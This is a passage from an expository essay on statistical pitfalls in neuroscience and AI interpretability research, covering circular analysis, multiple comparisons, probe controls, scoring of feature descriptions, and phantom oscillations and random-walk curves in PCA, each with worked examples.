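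Control tasks are still standard, but a highly selective probe can still rely on something that merely accompanies the property, just as neurons that follow the probability of choice can be mistaken for action-value neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, therefore goes too far when it describes high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property. Selectivity also doesn't replace splitting the data by document or comparing the results with those from an untrained network.

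Some recent studies design their controls to test for a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) examines activations from a model's written reasoning and trains probes to predict which ones will lead to a correct answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning work more often than later ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The study uses two controls to test for this. The first gives all activations at a given position the same random label, so a probe can succeed only by detecting position. The second shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserves the effect of position but removes any other link between activations and labels. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the second control, by an average of 0.28 in ROC area for one model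 and 0.26 for the other.

Position therefore can't explain the result. But activations from the same piece of reasoning probably resemble each other and tend to share a label, and shuffling separately at each position breaks up that pattern. Swapping the labels of whole pieces of reasoning, as *Refit the Probe* does with its sequences, would be a stricter test.

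## Selecting units and testing them on separate data

A good chance baseline controls the error rate of a single test, but researchers with thousands of units usually test every one and then describe those that pass. This can go wrong in two ways. If they don't correct for the number of tests, some units will pass by luck. And if they measure an effect in the selected units with the same data they used to select them, the estimate will be too high, even when the effect is real.

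Both errors became famous in 2009 through work on functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). An fMRI scanner tracks blood oxygen, a proxy for neural activity, in tens of thousands of small blocks of brain called voxels.

### A dead salmon and a weather station

In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what the people were feeling. For each of 8,064 voxels, they compared the signal during the photographs with the signal during rest. Sixteen voxels passed a cut-off of p < 0.001, including a cluster inside the fish's brain cavity.

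Chance should put about 8 voxels past that cut-off. The salmon probably had more because the team, following common practice, did not correct for autocorrelation. They had also smoothed the images, which spreads noise between neighbouring voxels and makes false positives clump. They then applied two standard corrections. One limits the probability of any false positive, and the other limits the expected share of false positives among the voxels that pass. No voxels passed under either correction, even with the limit relaxed to 25 per cent.

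In their later journal article, Bennett and colleagues counted how often researchers made such corrections. In 2008, 74 per cent of the relevant fMRI studies in the journal *NeuroImage* included them, but only 9 of 42 at one conference poster session did. A later paper named after the fish, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, discusses methods that find plausible explanations in untrained networks.

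The second error can survive these corrections. Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, noticed that many papers reported correlations above 0.8 between brain activity and personality. Measurement error limits how high such a correlation should be:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B).

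Reliability here means how closely repeated measurements agree. If reliability is 0.8 for a questionnaire and 0.7 for a voxel, both optimistic values, even a perfect relationship between what they measure should give an observed correlation of only about 0.75.

Vul and colleagues asked how the correlations in 55 papers had been calculated, and got answers for 53. In 28 of these, the researchers had correlated every voxel with the personality score, selected the voxels with high correlations, and used the same data to report the correlation in those voxels.

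The team simulated this procedure with 10 people and 10,000 voxels, using only noise as data. They kept voxels with a positive correlation at p < 0.01. With 10 people, that threshold requires a correlation of about 0.72, so all the chosen voxels had high correlations. The resulting scatterplots looked convincing, with no outliers responsible for the trend. The team also tried this with real data and found that temperature readings from a weather station on Adak Island, Alaska, had a correlation of −0.87 with a set of stocks. They had chosen the stocks from 3,315 on the New York exchange, using ten days of prices.

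Selection can also create a false contrast between groups. In one study, activity in the insula, a region deep in the cortex, correlated with jealousy at 0.88 in men and −0.03 in women. In a second region, the correlation was 0.88 in women and −0.07 in men. The researchers had picked the first region for its correlation in men and the second for its correlation in women. Selection therefore inflated only one of the two figures in each region, so noise alone could produce this pattern.

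### What the critics disputed

Matthew Lieberman, whose papers were among those criticised, replied with Elliot Berkman and Tor Wager in *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo* (2009). They argued that a search of the whole brain is a single, valid test of where a correlation exists, and that the reported correlations merely describe what the search found. Their simulation showed that noise alone rarely produces very high correlations in samples of typical size. They also estimated that the correlations were inflated by about 0.12 on average, which they considered modest. In *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) "Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies"*, Nichols and Poline (2009) argued that the criticism was overstated and cast suspicion on sound methods.

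In *Reply to comments on "Puzzlingly high correlations in fMRI studies"* (2009), Vul's team noted that the studies in their survey had 18 subjects on average, but those that reported correlations of 0.8 averaged 12 and never had more than 16. They also gave examples of researchers treating the size of a correlation as a finding. One paper concluded that brain activity explained nearly five times as much variance as a questionnaire did, and a press bulletin quoted a researcher calling some correlations "insanely strong". They knew of only one reanalysis with independent data, in which a correlation of about 0.81 fell to about 0.56, reducing the share of variance explained from 66 to 31 per cent.

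None of the critics denied that selection inflates the correlations. Lieberman and colleagues are right that a properly corrected search can show that a correlation exists, so the survey did not prove that the 28 papers had found nothing. But such a search doesn't give a fair estimate of how strong the correlation is, and conclusions in several papers depended on its strength. The figure of 0.12 isn't much help either, because it comes from comparing the 28 papers with others in the survey. Those others may also have exaggerated correlations, because small studies tend to be published only when their results are significant.

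### Splitting the data too late

In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues showed that the problem went well beyond personality research. They read all 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008 and found at least one circular analysis in 57 of them (42 per cent). Another 20 gave too little detail to judge. They did not think all 57 papers were wrong in their main claims, since the circular step was sometimes minor and the distortion sometimes small.

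In one of their demonstrations, people in a scanner looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was alive or whether it was pleasant. The team first used all the data to choose the voxels that distinguished between any two conditions. They then trained a decoder on the odd-numbered scanner runs and tested it on the even-numbered ones. The decoder identified both the type of object and the task more than 90 per cent of the time, but it did equally well on random numbers.

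The team trained the decoder without the test runs but used those runs when selecting voxels. Among thousands of noise voxels, some respond similarly in the odd and even runs by chance, and selecting on all the data favours them. When the team selected voxels without the test runs, accuracy on random numbers fell to chance level. On the real data, accuracy for the task also fell to chance level, while accuracy for object type fell to about 75 per cent and remained significant.

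Choosing units by one measure and testing them on another can still bias the result if both use the same data. One team simulated a region that was equally active in conditions A and B and inactive in C and D. They selected voxels by the difference between A and D, properly correcting for multiple tests. In 20 of 100 simulations, the selected voxels seemed significantly more active in A than in B, when about 5 would be expected by chance. Noise that raised a voxel's response in A had also made it more likely to be selected.

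A decade later, Button (2019), in *Double dipping revisited*, judged that the practice had not ended. The average fMRI study in 2015 had 19 participants, and splitting a sample that small leaves little data for selection or testing. Button adds that researchers can also undermine a split by choosing the selection rule after they have seen which one gives an interesting result. She recommends that they register the rule before collecting data.

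### Tuning curves and sequences from noise

The same error can produce tuning curves. In another simulation, Kriegeskorte and colleagues gave 500 units random responses to four conditions and grouped the units by the condition with the largest response. Each group's average had a clear peak at its own condition. If the responses have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a unit's largest response is 1.03 on average, and its other three average −0.34. With about 125 units in a group, the peak is more than ten standard errors above zero, so the tuning looks strong and highly significant.

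Plots of place cells often use a finer version of this sorting. Each row shows one cell's average activity along a track, scaled so that its highest value is 1, and the researcher orders the rows by the position of the peak. Researchers make similar plots for "time cells", which fire at particular moments during a delay. Every row has a highest value somewhere, so this sorting produces a diagonal band of peaks from any data, including noise. Even noise can therefore look like a population of cells firing in sequence as the animal runs. With 50 independent bins of noise, the peak of a row averages about 2.2 standard deviations above the mean, and smoothing widens the peaks into a convincing band.

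The remedy is to order the cells by their peaks on half of the laps and plot their activity on the other half in that order. If the activity is only noise, its expected value at each cell's original peak is the overall average, so the diagonal disappears. The diagonal remains if cells do prefer particular places, though usually with more scatter. Zhang and Zador (2023) plot activity on odd trials in the order of the peaks on even trials. *Place field dynamics in retrosplenial cortex compared to hippocampus* takes the order from five randomly chosen laps of the last ten in an environment and plots the remaining laps.

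Other researchers compare the sorted plot with sorted surrogate data. *Visual cue-related activity of cells in the medial entorhinal cortex during navigation* divides the average firing rate within the diagonal band by the average rate outside it. The ratio was 1.8 for 100 cells that responded to landmarks and 1.2 when the same cells' data were shuffled and then sorted in the same way. Sorting therefore explains part of the amount by which the real ratio exceeds 1. *Dissociated sequential activity and stimulus encoding in the dorsomedial striatum* makes a similar comparison with randomly time-shifted data. It also checks whether cells keep their order between delays of 10 and 5 seconds. The order did not persist in the shifted data.

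Plotting separate laps gives a result that is easier to judge than a ratio, but it has the same weakness as the decoder. Suppose a researcher uses every lap to test 1,000 untuned cells for stable fields, and keeps the 50 or so that pass at the 5 per cent level. Those cells passed because their odd and even laps happened to agree, so sorting them on the odd laps and plotting the even ones will still give a diagonal. To avoid this, the researcher has to choose both the cells and their order using only laps that are not in the plot.

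### The best of 16,384 latents

Searching a sparse autoencoder (SAE) for a latent that tracks a label is much like searching a brain for a voxel that does. Suppose an SAE has 16,384 latents that are pure noise, and a researcher correlates each one with a label, such as whether a text is deceptive, over 200 independent texts. For a single latent, the correlation has a standard deviation of about 0.07, so a value of 0.29 is about four standard deviations from zero and has a p-value of roughly 0.00003. But among 16,384 latents, a correlation of about that size is expected by chance. The table gives the average absolute value of the strongest correlation and the result of testing that latent on new texts.

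| Texts used to choose the latent | Strongest correlation among 16,384 noise latents | Same latent on as many new texts, 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.55 | between −0.28 and 0.28 |
| 100 | 0.40 | between −0.20 and 0.20 |
| 200 | 0.29 | between −0.14 and 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | between −0.06 and 0.06 |

The selected latent's correlation on new texts is zero on average. If the researcher splits only 200 texts in half, its correlation will be even higher on the first half, about 0.40, but will still average zero on the second. Searching 30 layers instead of one raises the correlation for 200 texts only from 0.29 to about 0.34, so the number of texts matters much more than the number of latents.

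A Bonferroni correction for 16,384 tests raises the cut-off to about 0.32, which excludes most latents that would pass by chance, but it can still leave real effects overestimated. A latent whose true correlation with the label is 0.2 will pass only about 3 per cent of the time, when luck has raised its measured correlation to about 0.35 on average. Measuring it again on new texts would give an estimate of around 0.2. A stricter cut-off therefore reduces false discoveries but exaggerates the weak effects that pass by a larger amount.

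Real latents are mostly zero and often overlap in what they respond to, so the exact figures will differ. A researcher can find the right figures by shuffling the labels among texts, repeating the entire search, including every choice that depended on the labels, and recording the strongest correlation each time. Science News' *Trawling the brain* describes a similar check on a brain study that had found 13 regions where men and women differed during a language task. When the researchers regrouped the participants into random mixes of men and women, they found 14 regions that differed between the groups.

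A held-out set also becomes less reliable as researchers reuse it. If a researcher tests the 20 best noise latents on the same 200 new texts and reports only the one with the highest correlation, that correlation will be about 0.15 by chance.

### Scoring descriptions of features

Automated interpretation usually includes a split of this kind. In OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), one model wrote a description of a neuron from some of the text that activated it. Another model used the description to predict the neuron's activations on different text, and the score measured how well the predictions matched the actual activations. In many later methods, the model predicts only whether the unit activates on a passage.

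*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for comparing sparse autoencoders, includes a score of this type. By default, a judge model receives a latent's description and 14 passages that were not used to write the description. Four come from text that activates the latent, and ten are random. The score is the share of passages that the judge classifies correctly. If none of the random passages activates the latent, a judge that labelled every passage as non-activating would score 71 per cent. A score of 75 per cent is therefore much weaker evidence for a description than it sounds.

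Testing a description on held-out passages from the same source can show that it fits only the examples it was based on, but not that it fits only one kind of text. Held-out sentences from Quora would probably have confirmed the description of the song-title neuron that Bolukbasi and colleagues examined, and only text from another source would have shown its limits. One test in *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) partly avoids this problem by having a language model write new text to fit the description, then comparing the unit's activations on that text with its activations on ordinary text.

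Random passages also make the judge's task too easy. Suppose a latent activates only on French legal documents, and its description is "French text". A judge given ten activating passages and ten random English ones will classify all 20 correctly. Contrast examples are passages that resemble the activating ones but do not activate the unit, such as French recipes and match reports. If ten of these replace the English passages, the judge will label all 20 as activating and score 50 per cent. Showing contrast examples to the model that writes the description can also help, because they show that the description needs to mention law. The contrast examples also need to be split, with some used to write the description and others to score it.

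Even a held-out score becomes biased when researchers use it to choose which features to show. If a judge guesses at random whether each of 20 passages activates a latent, and half of them do, it will get 16 or more right 0.6 per cent of the time. Across 16,384 latents with worthless descriptions, about 97 would score 80 per cent or better, more than enough to supply a paper's examples. On 20 fresh passages, those 97 would average 50 per cent, and probably no more than one would reach 80 per cent again. A researcher who picks features by score, or keeps the best of several descriptions for each feature, therefore needs three sets of passages: one to write the descriptions, one to choose among them, and one to produce the scores in the paper.

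Testing the chosen features on separate data makes their scores accurate, but it doesn't make those features typical. Kriegeskorte and colleagues compare circular analysis to retouching photographs, and selective reporting to publishing only some of them. The OpenAI project found more than 1,000 neurons whose descriptions scored at least 0.8, out of 307,200 in the model, or about 0.3 per cent. Ten of those neurons could all be genuine and still badly mislead a reader about the other 99.7 per cent. The simplest protection is to publish the scores of a random sample of units next to the chosen examples. Language model researchers have less excuse than the fMRI laboratories for leaving this out, since they can easily test another thousand passages.

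## Reading principal components: oscillations and curves produced from smooth data

Principal component analysis (PCA) is a standard way to summarise the activity of many units at once. When data change smoothly over time, or along some other axis, the components tend to look like sine waves even if nothing in the data oscillates. Testing on separate data protects against units that look good by luck, but not against a pattern that the method would produce from almost any data, because that pattern appears in both sets.

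Maxwell Shinn named these waves "phantom oscillations" in *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023). Shinn traced them to two properties of almost all neural recordings: activity changes smoothly, and the same response comes a little earlier in some units or trials than in others. Shinn also showed that ordinary cross-validation does not detect them. In a commentary on the paper, *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (2023), Dyer and Kording warn that any result from a method of this kind is compatible with many underlying realities.

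### What PCA computes

PCA replaces many units with a few weighted sums of them, chosen to keep as much of the variance as possible. Suppose two units each have a variance of 5 and a covariance of 4, so they mostly rise and fall together. If both get a weight of 1/√2, the weighted sum has a variance of 9. If one weight is changed to −1/√2, the variance is 1. The first component is therefore the sum, with 90 per cent of the total variance, and the second is the difference.

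With N units, the variances and covariances form an N × N matrix C. For a list of weights w whose squares add up to 1, the weighted sum has variance wᵀCw. The weights that maximise this satisfy

Cw = λw,

which makes w an eigenvector of C, and λ is the variance along it. Each later component captures as much of the remaining variance as it can while staying at right angles to the earlier ones.

Researchers usually plot a component's time course, p(t) = w₁x₁(t) + … + w_N x_N(t), where xᵢ(t) is the activity of unit i at time t, measured from that unit's average. The time course obeys an equation of its own. Let K(s,t) = x₁(s)x₁(t) + … + x_N(s)x_N(t), which measures how similar the whole population's activity is at times s and t. Substituting the definition of p into the equation for w gives

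Σₜ K(s,t) p(t) = μ p(s),

where μ is λ times the number of time points. So K alone determines the shape of every curve on the plot. Two large populations that have nothing to do with each other can have almost the same K, just because their activity changes at the same speed, and their components will then look alike.

### Waves from smoothness

In many recordings, the similarity between two moments depends mainly on how far apart they are. K(s,t) is then a function c of the lag s − t, and each row of the matrix is the row above shifted along by one place. To see what the components look like, try a cosine as the time course:

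Σₜ c(s − t) cos(ωt) = [Σᵤ c(u) cos(ωu)] × cos(ωs).

The sine terms cancel because c is the same for positive and negative lags. This leaves the original cosine multiplied by a number, so the cosine solves the equation at every frequency ω. The result is exact for a recording with no ends. In a real recording, the ends distort the waves slightly, and the leading components complete roughly half a cycle, one cycle, one and a half cycles and so on.

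The number in square brackets is the variance at that frequency. Smooth data have most of their variance at low frequencies, so the first components are the slowest waves. Unsmoothed noise has equal variance at all frequencies, so waves capture no more variance than any other shape. But experimenters usually smooth spike trains before they run PCA, and that smoothing is enough to produce the waves.

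The waves account for more of the variance when fluctuations in the data last longer relative to the recording. If an experimenter smooths pure noise with a Gaussian whose standard deviation is 50 milliseconds, a common choice, the first component of a three-second trial will carry only about 6 per cent of the variance in a large population, and each of the next dozen will carry nearly as much. Fluctuations that last as long as the trial produce a few large components, which are much easier to mistake for a discovery.

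Geneticists encountered the same effect earlier. *Spaghetti's Shadows are Spirali-Shaped* (2020), a blog post that explains the mathematics, recounts that *The History and Geography of Human Genes*, a 1994 book by Luca Cavalli-Sforza and colleagues, applied PCA to genetic data and found periodic patterns. The geneticists interpreted gradients and waves on their maps as traces of particular ancient migrations. In 2008 John Novembre and Matthew Stephens showed that similar maps arise as long as people who live near each other are more alike genetically than people who live far apart. The migrations may have happened, but the waves were not good evidence for them.

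### Waves from small differences in timing

Components can also look like waves when every unit produces the same brief response at slightly different times. Kobak, Brendel and colleagues (2016), in *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data*, saw this in recordings of 832 neurons from the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. The monkeys felt two vibrations on a fingertip, three seconds apart, and reported which was faster. The team used a version of PCA that separates activity related to the stimulus from activity related to the decision. The second and third decision components closely resembled the first and second derivatives of the leading one.

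To explain this, suppose that unit i carries a signal z(t) with strength aᵢ, shifted in time by a small amount τᵢ. A Taylor expansion gives

yᵢ(t) = aᵢ z(t + τᵢ) ≈ aᵢ z(t) + aᵢτᵢ z′(t).

Every unit is now approximately a mixture of two curves, the signal and its slope. If bᵢ = aᵢτᵢ, and angle brackets mean an average over time, the covariance matrix is approximately

C ≈ aaᵀ⟨z²⟩ + bbᵀ⟨z′²⟩.

The cross terms vanish if the signal ends at the level where it began. PCA will then return z as one component and z′ as another if a and b are also at right angles, which is roughly true when the shifts average zero and don't depend on the strength of the response. Keeping more terms of the expansion adds components shaped like higher derivatives.

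The slope of a single bump has one peak and one trough, and the next derivative has one more hump, so the series looks like waves of increasing frequency. If the bump is a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 200 milliseconds and the shifts have a standard deviation of 50 milliseconds, the second component has about 3 per cent as much variance as the first. If the shifts have a standard deviation of 100 milliseconds, it has about 10 per cent, which is large enough for a researcher to plot and interpret, even though each unit responded only once.

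The second component reflects a real difference in when the units responded. If neurons in one brain fire in a consistent order, that could be an important finding. But it is a mistake to treat the component as a second signal that the population carries alongside the first. Some of the shifts in the monkey data also have a more mundane explanation, because Kobak and colleagues pooled neurons from different sessions, and a monkey's reaction times vary from day to day.

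Averaging can create the same problem. *How does neural activity encode spontaneous motor behavior in zebrafish larvae?* (2020) compares two ways of applying PCA to three-second stretches of brain activity. Averaging the data before PCA produced third and fourth components that looked like sine waves. The study attributes these to small offsets between underlying signals and relies on the other method.

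Larger shifts again produce sine-wave components, as smooth data does. In a blog post, Konstantin (2012) generated a random step-shaped signal and made 1,000 copies, shifting each by a random amount and wrapping whatever ran off one end around to the other. With enough copies, K depends only on the lag, so the components are sine waves. But the first components have the frequencies that are strongest in the original signal, which need not be the slowest.

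### A parabola from a random walk

Principal components can look orderly even when the data are pure noise, as with random walks. Suppose many units each take a random step up or down at every moment, independently of one another. The similarity between two moments then depends on when they occur as well as on the lag between them, so the argument above doesn't strictly apply, but the components are still waves.

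Measure time from 0 at the start of the walk to 1 at the end, and subtract each unit's average over the walk. For a long walk, the equation for the time course becomes an integral, ∫K(s,t)p(t)dt = λp(s). Differentiating both sides twice with respect to s leaves

λp″(s) = −p(s),

and the slope of p has to be zero at both ends. The solutions are cosines, pₖ(t) = cos(kπt) for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, with variance λₖ = 1/(k²π²). Because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, component k explains a share 6/(π²k²) of the total.

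| Component | Cycles over the whole walk | Share of variance | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ½ | 60.8% | 60.8% |
| 2 | 1 | 15.2% | 76.0% |
| 3 | 1½ | 6.8% | 82.7% |
| 4 | 2 | 3.8% | 86.5% |
| 5 | 2½ | 2.4% | 89.0% |

The size of each component is the square root of its variance, so the second is half as large as the first. Plotting the second against the first therefore gives the points x = cos(πt) and y = ½cos(2πt). Since cos(2θ) = 2cos²θ − 1, these points satisfy

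y = x² − ½,

which is a parabola. The walk appears to travel steadily from one side of the plot to the other, and to turn around on the vertical axis exactly halfway through.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, proved that for long random walks in many dimensions, most of the variance lies in the first few components, and plotting any two components against each other gives a Lissajous curve, the figure that one sine wave traces against another. They extended the results to walks with momentum and walks pulled back towards a minimum.

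Random walks undermine the common argument that activity must be "low-dimensional" because two components explain most of its variance. A random walk in 1,000 dimensions has no preferred direction, but any one long walk will have about 76 per cent of its variance in two components. Cross-validation also fails, because a second random walk, generated separately, would give the same parabola, possibly flipped. A researcher could split the units in half, or repeat the experiment in another animal, and find the "same" dynamics each time.

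### Training runs and layers

Machine-learning researchers often save a network's weights at intervals during training and use PCA to plot the weights' path. *Visualizing Deep Network Training Trajectories* (2016) reported oscillations and even Lissajous curves in such plots that were difficult to explain. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein note that the first two components in these plots typically explain more than 80 per cent of the variance.

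That isn't far above the 76 per cent expected from noise, and a small amount of steady drift can account for the difference. The first cosine accounts for 98.6 per cent of the variance of a straight line. If drift accounts for a fifth of the total variance and a random walk for the rest, the first two components will explain about 80 per cent. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein examined an image classifier with a single linear layer, a small fully connected network, and ResNet-50, a much larger image network. In all three, the variances and plotted paths resembled those of a random walk with drift.

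These networks had certainly learned something, and the drift presumably includes the movement that reduced their errors. But a smooth curve on such a plot is poor evidence that training passes through distinct phases, because a random walk with drift also produces a smooth curve.

The LessWrong forum post *the purposeful drunkard* gives an example of how easily this can mislead. The post's author and Nina Panickssery were using a sampler, a program that makes small random changes to a trained network's weights to explore nearby settings. Their other measurements suggested that the sampler was unbiased, but a plot of its first two components showed a clear curve, so they concluded that it must still be drifting in some hidden directions. The author later tried PCA on simulated random walks and got similar pictures. The simulated path still looked random in five dimensions, but it became much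 smoother as the number of dimensions rose to 25, 100 and then 500.

The post describes a similar misreading of activations plotted across layers. In most language models, each layer adds its output to a running total, so even unrelated outputs would add up to something like a random walk. The first principal component of such a walk changes steadily with depth, while the second peaks in the middle layers and then falls back. These shapes therefore don't by themselves show that the model builds up one property throughout and uses another only in the middle.

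One commenter warns against the opposite mistake of dismissing every such curve. The commenter argues that if a network develops in stages, the first component can act as a "developmental clock", so that the second component's turning point marks the midpoint of development, even when that midpoint is far from the middle of the run. The commenter had seen this in a few systems but had only partly worked out a proof.

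An off-centre turning point does not by itself establish such stages, because a random walk also turns earlier if its first steps are larger, as a network's might be when its learning rate falls during training. The turning point is convincing evidence of stages only when it coincides with a change measured separately, such as when the error on new data stops falling.

Another commenter proposes permuting the data to break their correlations, running PCA on each permuted version, and comparing the variances. This has the same flaw as shuffling trials when signals drift. Take a random walk of 200 steps in 1,024 dimensions, the size used in the code that accompanies *Spaghetti's Shadows are Spirali-Shaped*. The first component explains about 61 per cent of its variance, but would explain less than 2 per cent after the time points were shuffled separately in each dimension, so the random walk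 would easily pass the test.

A better surrogate still accumulates changes across layers or checkpoints. To make one, the researcher can take the change at each layer, or from one saved checkpoint to the next, reverse the sign of some changes at random, and add them all up again. This preserves the size of every step but removes any consistent direction. If the resulting curves look like the original ones, the original plot shows little more than that the changes add up.

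### Checking whether a wave is real

Brains do produce rhythms, and PCA can find them, so a wave-shaped component may reflect a real oscillation. Smooth data without an oscillation can also produce such a component, so researchers need other evidence to identify the source. The table compares what they should expect from each source when the components are functions of time.

| Check | Smoothness alone | One response at varying times | A sustained rhythm |
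|---|---|---|---|
| Double the length of the window | The waves stretch to about twice the period | Little change | The period stays the same |
| Compare variance across components | Falls steadily as frequency rises | Falls steadily, with each component shaped like the slope of the one before | One component, or a pair at the same frequency, stands out |
| Look at the raw traces | No repeating cycle | A single response, earlier or later | Repeated cycles, if noise doesn't hide them |
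| Shift units to line up their responses | The waves remain | The later components shrink | The rhythm remains |

A rhythm produces two components instead of one when different units peak at different points in the cycle. The two components are waves of the same frequency, a quarter of a cycle apart. Such a pair helps distinguish a rhythm from an effect of smoothness only when the axis has two ends. On a circular axis, such as compass direction, smoothness alone also produces pairs of waves with equal variance, so a ring on the plot is not enough evidence of a rhythm.

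Surrogate data allow a more formal comparison. Researchers can generate them from a random walk or, as in Brookshire's tests of attention, from an autoregressive model fitted to the data, and should put them through the same filtering, averaging and PCA as the real activity. Phase randomisation is unsuitable here because it preserves any rhythm in the data, but it can test whether units share their timing if each unit is randomised separately.

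The researcher also has to choose a measure that fits the claim. If the first component explains more variance in the real data than in the surrogate data, the units probably share some activity, but that activity need not be rhythmic. To support a claim of oscillation, the researcher should compare the peak at a particular frequency in the real and surrogate data.

*Intrinsic macroscale oscillatory modes driving long range functional connectivity* argues for real waves in rat brains. It filtered out fluctuations faster than 0.3 cycles a second from very fast fMRI recordings, extracted components, and interpreted these components as natural modes of oscillation. It defends PCA partly on the grounds that the method does not assume the components oscillate. That is correct, but PCA will still produce oscillating components from smooth data, so this argument gives little evidence that the waves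 are real.

The comparison with deep anaesthesia is stronger. After the same filtering, the study found no particular spatial organisation in deeply anaesthetised rats, apart from very slow fluctuations across the whole brain. In the other conditions, the rises and falls of activity in distant areas were related in ways that recurred over time and were consistent across rats. The filter alone therefore can't explain the organisation. But anaesthesia may also change how smooth the signals are, so surrogates matched to each condition would be useful.

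*A critical initialization for biological neural networks* reports that, across recordings from the cortex and hippocampus, components with more variance changed more slowly, as its theory of neural networks predicts. But smoothness can also put slow components first, especially in short recordings, so the order alone can't show that the theory is right. Comparing the recordings with surrogates that have the same autocorrelation would show how much of the relationship smoothness doesn't explain.

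### A helix in a network trained on atomic nuclei

PCA can also produce waves along axes other than time. For example, a network that takes whole numbers as inputs learns an embedding for each number, a list of values that represents it inside the network. If neighbouring numbers get similar embeddings, these waves can appear along the number line.

In *From Neurons to Neutrons*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) used data on 3,363 nuclei to train networks to predict properties of a nucleus from its numbers of protons and neutrons. One such property was binding energy, the energy needed to pull the nucleus apart. When the team plotted the first three principal components of the embeddings, the numbers lay in order along a helix. They considered whether the helix was a phantom oscillation and gave two reasons to think it wasn't.

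One reason is that the network relies on the leading components. The team kept the first few, set the rest to zero, and passed the result through the remaining layers. A fairly small number of components recovered most of the network's accuracy. This shows that these directions matter to the output, but it can't rule out phantom oscillations. If the embeddings lay along an arbitrary smooth curve, the first few components would also be waves and would contain most of the information needed to tell the numbers apart.

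The other reason is that the components contain patterns that noise would not be expected to produce. The clearest is a split between even and odd numbers of protons, which appears in the third component. In a smooth sequence, this pattern should come last among the components, because it reverses at every step and so has the highest possible frequency. The split also makes physical sense, because protons tend to form pairs, as do neutrons, and nuclei with even numbers of them are more tightly bound. This is good evidence of real structure, though it supports the even-odd split more directly than it supports the helix.

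The best evidence for the helix itself comes from other experiments by Kitouni and colleagues. They fitted a helix to the embeddings, changed its shape, and observed the effect on the predictions. Stretching it along its axis shifted the predicted binding energies by a constant amount, and widening it made them fall off more sharply on either side of the most stable nuclei. The helix appeared only in networks trained to predict binding energy, whereas networks trained on many other properties put the numbers at least partly in order without forming one. If smoothness along the number line were enough to produce a helix, some of those networks should have had one too.

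Some doubt remains because the team fitted the helix to the part of the plot that looked most helical. A fair comparison would be to generate random curves as smooth as the real embeddings, pick the most helical part of each in the same way, and measure how well a helix fits. A real helix should also have two components that oscillate at the same frequency, a quarter of a cycle apart, while the first three components of a random walk complete half a cycle, one cycle, and one and a half cycles.

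The team also compared components from the network's penultimate layer with terms from established theories of the nucleus. The first component rises with the numbers of protons and neutrons and matches the largest term in a standard formula for binding energy. This is weak evidence, because the first component of almost any smooth surface would be a broad slope. Smoothness less easily explains two other matches. The seventh component alternates between even and odd numbers, like the formula's pairing term. The fifth has a staircase pattern that resembles the correction for "magic numbers", at which nuclei are unusually stable.

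### More flexible methods

Dyer and Kording show a more general limit of PCA with three sets of points that have identical principal components: a Gaussian cloud, several separate clouds, and a line drawing of a dinosaur. PCA can't distinguish them because it uses only the covariances. More flexible methods can, but they have their own assumptions. Dyer and Kording mention one, designed to detect rotating activity, that has found it in data where there was none, and others whose results depend on which pairs of examples the researcher chooses to treat as similar. They also discuss giving up on simple descriptions and training large models on many kinds of recording. That may well improve predictions, but it would leave open what the population represents.

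t-SNE and UMAP, two of the most popular flexible methods, draw maps that keep nearby points in the original data close together. They preserve long distances much less faithfully, so the sizes of clusters and the gaps between them can mislead, and some settings produce clumps from pure noise. A slowly changing signal often appears as a winding string, because each moment's nearest neighbours are the moments just before and after it. Biologists disagree about how much these distortions matter. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics* (2023), Tara Chari and Lior Pachter argued that they are too severe for the maps to be trusted. They forced data from cells into the outline of an elephant and found that, by their measures, it preserved the data about as well as the usual maps did. Jan Lause, Philipp Berens and Dmitry Kobak replied in 2024 that those measures overlooked the maps' strengths,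 and that t-SNE and UMAP keep similar cells together far better than the elephant does. They make a good case for using the maps to find possible groups, but the distances between groups remain unreliable. A researcher who finds a cluster of SAE latents on a UMAP plot should therefore check that the latents are also close together in the original space.

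## Testing whether a population pattern adds anything to single-unit tuning

Smoothness alone can produce waves in a population plot. Other shapes follow from tuning curves the researcher has already measured. If a hundred neurons each prefer a different compass direction, their joint activity will trace a loop as the direction turns. The loop is real, but reporting it as a separate discovery about the population counts the same evidence twice. To judge whether a ring, curve or rotation adds anything, a researcher needs to know what any set of units with the same tuning would produce.

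### A ring from ordinary tuning curves

Suppose N units respond to a direction θ. They share one bell-shaped tuning curve f, and their preferred directions φ₁, φ₂ and so on lie at even intervals around the circle, so unit i responds with f(θ − φᵢ). Any symmetrical curve of this kind is a sum of cosines:

f(x) = a₀ + a₁cos(x) + a₂cos(2x) + …

The covariance between two units depends only on the angle between their preferred directions, so the principal components come in pairs of waves. In the first pair, the weights are proportional to the cosine and the sine of each unit's preferred direction. With enough units to sample the bell finely, the weighted sums are

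Σ cos(φᵢ) f(θ − φᵢ) = ½Na₁ cos θ

Σ sin(φᵢ) f(θ − φᵢ) = ½Na₁ sin θ.

These are the coordinates of a point on a circle. The units don't have to be connected for this to happen, and could even come from different animals.

The table gives each pair's share of the variance for Gaussian tuning curves of three widths.

| Standard deviation of the tuning curve | First pair (the ring) | Second pair | Third pair |
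|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 32% | 26% | 19% |
| 30° | 64% | 28% | 7% |
| 60° | 96% | 4% | under 0.1% |

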